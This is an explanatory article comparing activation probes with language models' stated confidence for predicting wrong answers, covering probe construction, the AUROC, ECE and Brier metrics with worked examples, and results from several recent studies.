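# Activation probes and trained verbal reports as ways of learning when a language model is wrong

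## What are an activation probe and a stated confidence, and how are they scored?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. A stated confidence is the model's own estimate of this, written in text, such as "95%" or "highly likely". Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on or supervise a model want such an estimate, at least to decide which answers to check by hand.

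The two methods need different access. Anyone who can type a question can also ask for a confidence. A probe needs the model's internals, which a company selling access through a text-only interface does not hand over. (There is a third route, which is to sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree. It needs no internals, but it takes roughly ten times the computation.)

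### Activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for that token. This vector is the activation, which many papers call the hidden state. The open model Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*). A 200-token response from this model therefore produces 8,000 vectors, and a probe usually reads just one of them.

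Whoever builds a probe has to choose which token and layer to take the activation from. The token matters because these models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only the text up to its own position. An activation at the last token of the question comes before any answer exists, so it can at best reflect how well the model tends to do on similar questions. If the model reasons in text first, an activation just before the answer can also reflect how the reasoning went. An activation just after the answer can reflect the particular answer.

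A probe at the end of the question therefore gives the same score to every answer the model might sample, right or wrong, as Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They proposed probing the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and then goes on about the city. They measured each position by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the whole response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself.

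The choice of layer also matters, but its effect is more regular. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations at the end of the question in six open models. They found that early layers did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle layers. Xi and colleagues found their best layers about 60 to 65% of the way through the model. Researchers choose a layer by trying many and keeping the one that works best on questions set aside for this purpose, rather than by deriving it from theory.

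### The linear probe, step by step

The usual probe is linear, and building one takes four steps.

1. Put several thousand questions with known answers to the model. Save each response, along with the activation at the chosen token and layer.
2. Mark each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit the probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, so that its output $p$ comes as close as possible to those marks.
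4. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting or in the choice of layer.

In the formula, $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant $b$ shifts the total. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For example, totals of −2, 0 and 2 become scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Fitting the probe means searching for the $w$ and $b$ that give the smallest average penalty, without changing the language model. If $p$ is the score, the penalty is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1 if the answer was right and 2.3 if it was wrong.

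Xi and colleagues trained a probe this way on about 10,000 responses to questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. A probe with 5,120 weights and only twice as many examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training set, so they also penalized large weights. They tried 1,760 combinations of layer, penalty strength and type of activation on Qwen3-14B, chose one using separate TriviaQA questions, and then scored it on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets. Three of those datasets were out of domain, meaning that nothing from them was in the training data.

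Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler version. They average the activations for right answers and for wrong answers separately, and take the difference between the two as $w$. The score of a new activation is how far it lies along that direction. These scores rank answers but aren't probabilities. The method needs very little data, since 160 questions gave solid results and 2,560 did as well as more than 48,000.

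Step 2 is the dull one, and errors there can overturn a result. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, marked answers automatically by comparing them with a list of accepted strings. A check against human markers then showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because a wordy model buries the right name in a longer sentence. With better marking, a model that had seemed to have the most informative confidence of the four fell to third. (Cacioli's confidence signal was token probability, which comes up shortly, but a probe learns from the same kind of marks and is no safer.)

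Linear probes are used partly because they take little compute and partly because their success means something fairly specific: right and wrong answers lie on different sides of a flat boundary in the model's own vectors, and little extra computation was needed to separate them. A bigger classifier could pick up more complicated patterns, but whether it does better seems to depend on the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found little or no benefit from using a small neural network instead in ordinary use. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B set to think at length, however, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 and the network's was 0.76. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds on five other open models and found the linear ones better throughout.

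### Stated confidence, token probability and P(True)

A stated confidence is obtained by asking the model how confident it is, and methods of asking vary a good deal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) show the model a question with its own earlier answer and have it pick one of ten grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. They also run a version that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. For Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia, the two versions scored nearly the same, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the grades and 0.73 for the numbers.

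Prompts also differ in when they ask for confidence. Some ask for the answer and the confidence together, for example "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Others ask for confidence only after the model has answered. Kale asks both before and after the answer, and borrows two terms from the psychology of memory, calling the early estimate a feeling of knowing and the late one a judgement of learning. Late estimates were better in nearly every comparison, though usually not by much. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through the problem can reveal difficulties that the question alone does not show.

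When models stated their confidence on a 0–100 scale, more than 78% of responses used just three round values, according to a study that Cacioli cites. If half the answers get 95, the score can't separate them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) partly fixes this by using the probabilities the model gave to the digits it did not write, so that a "95" counts for less if the model also gave "85" a high probability. This raised AUROC by only 0.9 percentage points. Models also sometimes fail to state a usable confidence. On one of the datasets of Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave one in only 72% of its responses, while the probe could score every response.

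The digit trick relies on token probability, a different source of confidence that is easy to confuse with stated confidence. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token probability combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually as an average so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. This doesn't involve asking the model how confident it is. However, it measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim itself. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observe in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model would assert the claim in some form nearly every time.

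Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four datasets. They held the answers, stated confidences and marks fixed, and changed only the prompt after which they read the token probability. Its AUROC averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it did better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. A claim that either method beats the other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

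P(True) falls between a probe and a stated confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and an answer the model proposed, ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model puts on (A). As with stated confidence, the model is asked about its answer in words, but the score comes from its output probabilities rather than a number it writes. Later versions differ slightly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), for instance, adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", because a capital letter or a leading space makes a different token. P(True) varies smoothly instead of clumping on round values, and computing it requires access to token probabilities but not activations. It is not necessarily a good estimate of the chance that the answer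 is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, it hovered near 50% for typical answers.

### Three ways to score a confidence

Each of these methods gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, or at least a ranking, and each answer is also marked right or wrong. Researchers then measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how well the scores match the observed rate of success. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

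AUROC measures discrimination alone. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count the share of pairs in which the right one has the higher score. A tie counts as half, which amounts to the coin toss that *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses to settle ties. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. (The pairs normally mix answers to different questions, so a score can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones; within-question AUROC compares only answers to the same question.)

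ECE, the expected calibration error, measures calibration alone. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $b$, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin. Zero is best.

The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score needs no bins and reflects both discrimination and calibration. A confidence of 0.5 on every question gives a score of 0.25.

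Suppose a model answers eight questions, gets five right, and states 95% confidence in all eight answers. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. All the answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.625, so ECE is 0.325. The Brier score is the average of $0.05^2$ for each of the five right answers and $0.95^2$ for each of the three wrong ones, which is 0.34.

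A probe scores the same eight answers, giving the right ones 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are fifteen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the probe scores the right answer higher in all but one, where the right answer gets 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. AUROC is therefore 14/15, or 0.93. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin has an average score of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower bin has an average score of 0.27 and an accuracy of 0.33. Averaging the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by bin size, gives an ECE of about 0.04. The Brier score is 0.12.

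Correcting the model's overconfidence would improve its ECE but not its AUROC. Replacing every 95% with 62.5%, the model's actual success rate, lowers ECE to 0, which is better than the probe's. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all eight answers still have the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this same case as the reason to report AUROC alongside ECE. Similarly, halving all the probe's scores would make its calibration much worse without changing how well it ranks the answers.

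| Scores for the eight answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 95% for all | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.34 |
| Stated confidence, restated as 62.5% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Probe, every score halved | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Rescaling the scores can fix calibration but not discrimination, because it cannot create an ordering that the scores lack. That ordering often matters most to someone who has to act on single answers. A supervisor with time to check three of the eight answers would take the probe's three lowest scores and catch two of the three errors. With eight identical numbers, the supervisor would have to choose at random and would catch about one error on average, however well calibrated the numbers were. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the number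 itself, such as whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable, or when comparing the reliability of two models.

ECE also depends on the bins. Sorting the probe's eight scores into ten bins of equal width raises ECE from 0.04 to 0.29, because most bins then hold a single answer, which is either right or wrong and so never close to its score. Eight answers are too few for ten bins. With roughly 700 to 1,200 answers per test, Kim and Kang found that changing how ECE is estimated changed the difference between stated confidence and token probability by no more than 0.027. But papers bin answers differently (Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers), so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

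### Where the two methods came from

Both lines of work on a model's own errors took shape within about a year. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems. The target for each answer was the model's success rate on that type of problem. This was a crude target, since even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one because GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers in general. After training on addition and subtraction only, the stated confidences had a better Brier score than token probability on a new set of questions with several valid answers (0.22 against 0.37), but a worse one on multiplication and division (0.16 against 0.10). Two months later Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published P(True) and P(IK). P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer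 a question correctly, estimated before it has tried. They considered training the model to put P(IK) into words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and instead added a small extra output that reads the activation at the end of the question. This output reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia. It was not quite a probe in the sense used here, because the training adjusted the whole model along with the new output.

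Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a tool for studying the intermediate layers of a neural network. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the activations of an unchanged language model to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. Most of its data consisted of about 6,000 simple sentences on topics such as cities and chemical elements, which the language model read but had not written. They always tested the classifier on a topic absent from its training data. It was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, while prompting OPT-6.7b with a few examples to judge the same sentences gave 54% accuracy. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, which is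 closer to a model judging its own answers, the classifier's accuracy fell to 64% at the best layer, and prompting did no better than chance.

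## Do probes predict a model's errors better than the model does in words?

Probes usually predict a model's errors better than its stated confidence does, at least when nobody has trained the model to state its confidence. On factual questions, probes are often much better calibrated and moderately better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This advantage shrinks or disappears on some mathematics tests, on datasets much easier or harder than the probe's training data, and with at least one model whose stated confidence is already good. The comparison also unfairly favors probes, because fitting one takes hundreds or thousands of graded answers, while asking the model for a number takes none.

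### An early comparison

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting a verdict on a factual question from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small models by today's standards. The first used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The second used a linear probe on the last layer's activation, fitted on labeled question-answer pairs. The paper did not test confidence stated in words, but its comparison had most of the problems that later ones have had.

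The probe picked the right answer more often than the model did on all three datasets, but the margins varied widely. With GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the model 61.8% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), 88.6% and 84.1% on SciQ (science exam questions), and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK (true and false statements about well-known things). The model's score on CREAK is about what guessing would give. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. The probe was also much better calibrated, except on SciQ, where the model's own probabilities were already reasonable.

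When the two methods disagreed, the probe was often wrong. In most disagreements, at least one method was unsure. Often the model put a high probability on a wrong answer while the probe stayed near 50%, and often one method was confidently right on questions where the other was uninformative. Earlier papers had likened disagreements to lying when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's probabilities were right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two therefore did better than the probe alone in four of six cases, and reached 90.5% with GPT-J on SciQ.

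### Reasoning models on factual questions

Xi and colleagues ran a much fuller comparison that used stated confidence itself. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which work through a question in text before answering. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, ten times per question. The datasets were TriviaQA, EntityQuestions (simple questions about named people, places and things), NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) and SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions chosen to be hard).

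The model was prompted to think about both its answer and its confidence, then write the answer followed by a confidence score from 1 to 100. The probe, fitted only on TriviaQA, used the activation at the last token before the answer. The model therefore gave its score later than the probe's reading, when it could also use the text of its answer.

Two models, four datasets and three measures make 24 comparisons, and the probe did better in all of them. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with stated confidence first and the probe second in each cell:

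| Dataset | Answers right | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 / 0.015 | 0.825 / 0.948 | 0.184 / 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 / 0.014 | 0.812 / 0.913 | 0.455 / 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 / 0.078 | 0.705 / 0.826 | 0.416 / 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 / 0.075 | 0.627 / 0.704 | 0.532 / 0.076 | 0.062 |

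The AUROC scores on TriviaQA mean that stated confidence ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about one in six pairs, while the probe does so in about one in nineteen.

The last column gives the Brier score for assigning every answer the same confidence, the model's overall success rate $q$ on that dataset. This score equals $q(1-q)$, so it depends only on accuracy. Stated confidence barely beats this baseline on TriviaQA. On the other three datasets it does far worse than the baseline, and worse even than giving 50% for every answer, which would score 0.25.

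The probe comfortably beats the constant guess on three datasets but not on SimpleQA. Its ECE there is nearly nine times lower than that of stated confidence, mostly because it gives nearly every answer a low score. Low scores are appropriate for a model that gets 7% right, but they don't help much in finding the few right answers. The probe's lead in ranking is also uncertain on this dataset, since a second evaluation run put its AUROC at 0.67 ± 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from 0.63.

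The stated confidences contain more information about errors than their ECE suggests. Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into ten equal groups by Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence. In the lowest group, the model stated 68% on average and was right 14% of the time, while the probe's average score was 19%. In one of the higher groups, the model stated 91% on average and was right 55% of the time, and in the next it stated 94% and was right 89% of the time. The stated confidences therefore capture much of the ordering, but within a few points near the top of the scale, where an ordinary reader would be unlikely to look for it. Ministral's stated confidences ordered its answers less well. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 on SimpleQA to 0.73 on EntityQuestions, while its probe scored 0.63 and 0.90 on the same datasets.

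Qwen3-14B often failed to state a usable number, which could have biased the comparison. But the probe still did better on the questions where the model usually stated one. ECE averaged over the four datasets was 0.45 for stated confidence and 0.05 for the probe, and AUROC was 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.835 for the probe. Marking errors don't seem to explain the gap. Another language model marked the answers, and a check of 200 of its marks, in which people reviewed the suspicious ones, found one mistake.

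The probe also predicted errors better than stated confidence did on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues refitted the probe on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and got an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.729 for stated confidence. On a harder, related exam that they did not use for fitting, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.697.

### Before and after the answer

In that study, the probe and the stated number came from different points in the response. Kale removed this difference by reading the activation at the last token of the prompt that asks for the model's confidence, just before the model writes its number. Both estimates therefore use the same text.

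Kale did this before and after each answer, with five open models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters and nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. Unlike the TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues, these probes were trained and tested on questions from the same datasets. The table shows how much better the best probe did than stated confidence, averaged over the five models.

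| Domain | AUROC gain before the answer | AUROC gain after | ECE reduction before | ECE reduction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

 

Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. A model that gets 90% of an easy dataset right and states 90% confidence will look overconfident on such a selection. A probe fitted on the same selection, however, learns its artificial success rate. AUROC is the safer measure here because it does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers.

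The probes were still far from reliable. When applied after the model had answered, they had an average AUROC of 0.76 on factual recall, 0.72 on logic and 0.67 on mathematics. In mathematics, they therefore ranked a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Waiting for the answer helps the probe, but it costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as an estimate from the question alone. Kale therefore tried to get some of the benefit without the wait:

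1. Fit a probe on activations from after the answer, using the marks as usual.
2. Take that probe's score for each training question as a new target.
3. Fit a second linear predictor on activations from before the answer, so that its output comes as close as possible to those targets.

The idea is that a score of 0.6 or 0.95 is more informative than a 0 or 1. The second predictor had an AUROC of 0.731 on factual recall, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe before the answer and 0.756 for the probe after it. The corresponding figures were 0.696, 0.628 and 0.722 on logic, and 0.652, 0.634 and 0.668 on mathematics. By these averages, the method closes between half and three quarters of the gap between the two probes.

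Kale also found a benefit with only 25 training examples, but the probe that supplied the targets had used the whole training set, so the method reduces computation but not the number of answers that must be marked right or wrong. The benefit was inconsistent when the predictor was applied to a new domain, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a probe that read only the question, and they fitted it only on TriviaQA. They also asked each of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, how likely it was to answer the question correctly. Across the six models and six datasets, the probe had the higher AUROC in 33 of 36 cases. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. On questions about which country a city is in, the ranges were 0.73 to 0.88 for the probe and 0.50 to 0.76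 for stated confidence.

Some of that lead reflects how poor some models' stated confidences were. Those of Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B were at or near chance on most of the datasets, so almost any informative score would have beaten them. The study also tested a classifier that had no access to the model's activations and was trained only on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model and on whether each answer was marked correct. This classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, although the probe did better on nearly all the other factual tests. A predictor can therefore outperform the model's stated confidence on familiar kinds of question without looking inside the model.

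Some of the models answered some questions with "I don't know", even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction also tracks something like confidence. This is plausible, but they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting the probe, so the fitting itself pushed these questions towards low scores. It also means that some of the errors the probe predicts are already obvious from the model's answer.

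### Where the lead shrinks

Mathematics is the most frequent exception. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, and stated confidence did about as badly. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe on both GSM8K (0.60 against 0.50) and plain arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?" (0.91 against 0.84).

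The trouble seems to come mainly from moving a probe from trivia to word problems. Probes fitted on GSM8K itself did decently on GSM8K, and their direction in activation space had little in common with that of the trivia probes. Where the activation is taken from also seems to matter. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe, which uses the activation after the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.864 on Qwen3-14B's answers to MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence.

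That same probe was badly calibrated on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.398 against 0.045. Its scores there must have averaged around 0.55, although Qwen3-14B gets 94% of MATH-500 right. The probe had learned its scale from TriviaQA, where the model gets 73% right. The model stated about 95% confidence nearly every time, which happened to be close to its accuracy on MATH-500. Its stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.052, and a constant 94% would have scored 0.053. The probe would have worked well for deciding which answers to check, but anyone who took its scores as probabilities would have rejected many correct answers.

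The probes' calibration lead also shrinks with smaller changes of dataset. Kale fitted question-only probes on 500 examples from two datasets in a domain and tested them on the third. Averaged over domains, the probes' ECE was between 0.29 and 0.34 for the five models, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for the models' stated confidence before answering. The two sets of averages don't cover identical tests, but the probes' lead for any one model was only about 0.01 to 0.09. On familiar factual and logic datasets, it had been close to 0.2.

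The clearest result against the probe depends on the model rather than the subject. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared confidences given before the answer. They sampled 100 answers to each question and scored each confidence against the share that were right, $\mu$, rather than against a single answer. Their version of the Brier score is the average of $(s-\mu)^2$, where $s$ is the confidence. The ordinary Brier score is higher by the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$, because it also includes the chance variation in which answer is sampled. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, this variation adds 0.21 however good the confidence is.

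Yang and colleagues tested three open models on seven datasets. They also rescaled the models' stated confidence to make it more accurate, using isotonic regression on marked training questions. This method fits a rising curve from the stated numbers to the observed success rates, so "95" might become 60%. The table shows results for two of the models, and lower numbers are better.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: stated | rescaled | probe | gpt-oss-20b: stated | rescaled | probe |
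|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| MATH-500 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
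| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.157 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.146 |

For Qwen3-8B, the probe beat unscaled stated confidence on every dataset. For the third model, Olmo-3-7B, it also beat rescaled stated confidence on every dataset. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, however, stated confidence beat the probe on five of the seven datasets before rescaling and at least matched it on all seven afterward.

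One likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b reasons in text before it gives a number, while the probe read the activation at the end of the question, before any reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* had already found that a linear probe worked poorly on this model when the model reasoned at length. A probe that read the activation after the reasoning might have done better, but Yang and colleagues did not try one.

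Outsiders can't fit probes to the strongest closed models, so they can't check whether those models are more like gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-8B. They can only measure stated confidence, which Kale did for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The confidence GPT-5.4 stated after answering had an AUROC of 0.61 on factual recall, 0.69 on logic and 0.75 on mathematics. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 0.70, 0.70 and 0.79. The five open models ranged from 0.60 to 0.71 on factual recall, 0.55 to 0.63 on logic and 0.53 to 0.69 on mathematics.

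The closed models were thus better at logic and mathematics but not clearly better at factual recall, where the open models' probes had one of their larger leads. The closed models' calibration was uneven. On factual recall, ECE was 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19 for GPT-5.4, and on logic it was close to 0.3 for both. These figures clearly leave room for a probe to do better, but there is no public evidence on whether one would.

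### What the marks give the probe

Someone who fits a probe tells it, in effect, which of several thousand answers were right. Someone who asks an untrained model for a number gives it nothing of the kind. A probe could come out ahead merely because the marks reveal how often the model is right, even if its activations held no more information than its words. (For anyone with no marked answers at all, the comparison is moot, because they can't build a probe.)

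Rescaling is a simple way to adjust stated confidence using the same correctness labels the probe gets, and it shows which part of the probe's lead those labels account for. When Xi and colleagues rescaled Qwen3-14B's stated confidence with TriviaQA labels, its ECE on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. The labels can therefore account for the whole calibration lead on familiar questions. Rescaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stayed at 0.825, against 0.948 for the probe.

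The rescaling, fitted on TriviaQA marks, also transferred poorly to the other three datasets. It lowered average ECE there from 0.542 to 0.274, while the probe, also fitted on TriviaQA marks, had 0.062. By contrast, the rescaling in the SimpleQA row for Qwen3-8B in the table above uses marks that suit the test. Calibration error falls from 0.467 to 0.027, mostly because the model nearly always fails and the fitted curve lowers its confidence to match.

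Xi and colleagues also fitted a small classifier to the same marks, using features visible without activations: the stated number, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it and the token probability. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.858 on TriviaQA but only 0.697 on the other datasets, slightly below the stated number alone (0.715) and well below the probe (0.795). This is decent evidence that the probe's lead in ranking doesn't come from the marks alone.

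But a curve and a handful of cues make little use of 10,000 marks, whereas the probe has 5,120 weights to adjust. Training the model itself is a stronger test. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023, when they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers and compared its new output probabilities with a probe on the original model. The probe was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on BoolQ, but the trained model was 6.9 points more accurate on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. Because the experiment used an old model and token probabilities, it doesn't settle how well a model could state its confidence in words after training on the same marks as the probe.

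## Why does the stated number miss what the activations contain?

Researchers disagree about where information gets lost between a model's activations and its stated confidence. The model might improvise a number when asked, it might have a good estimate but fail to use it, or the number might track something other than correctness. The last explanation currently has the best support, at least for models not trained to state their confidence. Such a model seems to assess its answer before being asked, but the number it gives tracks how readily it would stand by the answer more closely than how likely the answer is to be right. Most of the evidence from inside models comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the largest ones.

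### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know when Gemma 3 27B computes the confidence it states. The model could compute it from the question and answer when prompted for a grade. Or it might compute it earlier, while processing the answer, store the result in the activation of a nearby token, and retrieve it later. They call the second possibility cached retrieval.

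In the prompt, a line break separates the model's earlier answer from the instructions about confidence grades, and the prompt ends with "Confidence:". The activation at the line break cannot reflect a request that comes later. If changing that activation changes the stated grade, the model must have computed something like confidence before the prompt requested it.

They tested this in several ways:

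- **Steering** means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues took the average activation for 25 answers that the model graded "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it graded "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break it did nothing, and neither did steering just before the answer.
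- **Patching** means damaging a run and then restoring one piece of it. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average input, which hid the answer from the model, and its confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in layer 25 alone, brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token brought back none.
- **Swapping** means moving an activation from one question to another. When the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer replaced that of a high-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had a smaller effect, so the activation does not just hold the content of the answer.
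- **Attention blocking** cuts the links through which one token's activation draws on earlier tokens. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated numbers, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

The last result came from a shortened prompt. With the full list of grades, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the information can also travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Cutting every later token off from the line break changed about 20% of the grades. The experiments support a path from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, with the first step happening in earlier layers.

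The main pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. But in Magistral, erasing the line-break activation did not affect the stated confidence. Its reasoning text seems to carry the same information, so the line break is one of several places where the model stores it.

Kumaran and colleagues then asked what the model stores in the line-break activation. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activation explained another 38%. They conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, rather than just reporting how probable the words were.

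But that evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. On the same trivia questions, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, while stated confidence had 0.71. Stated confidence therefore reflected little of a signal that was slightly better at finding errors.

Cached retrieval means the model doesn't improvise its number on request, but it doesn't explain why the number is worse than a probe. The model may not store the useful information, or it may lose that information when it turns what it stored into a grade. A good probe can't settle which, because it can decode information that the model doesn't use. In the study, probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, but changing the activation there had no effect on the grade.

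### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to read it out in the final step, when it generates the stated number. They studied the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

One linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that only asked for a solution. Another predicted the confidence the model would state, using activations from a prompt that only asked for a rating. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

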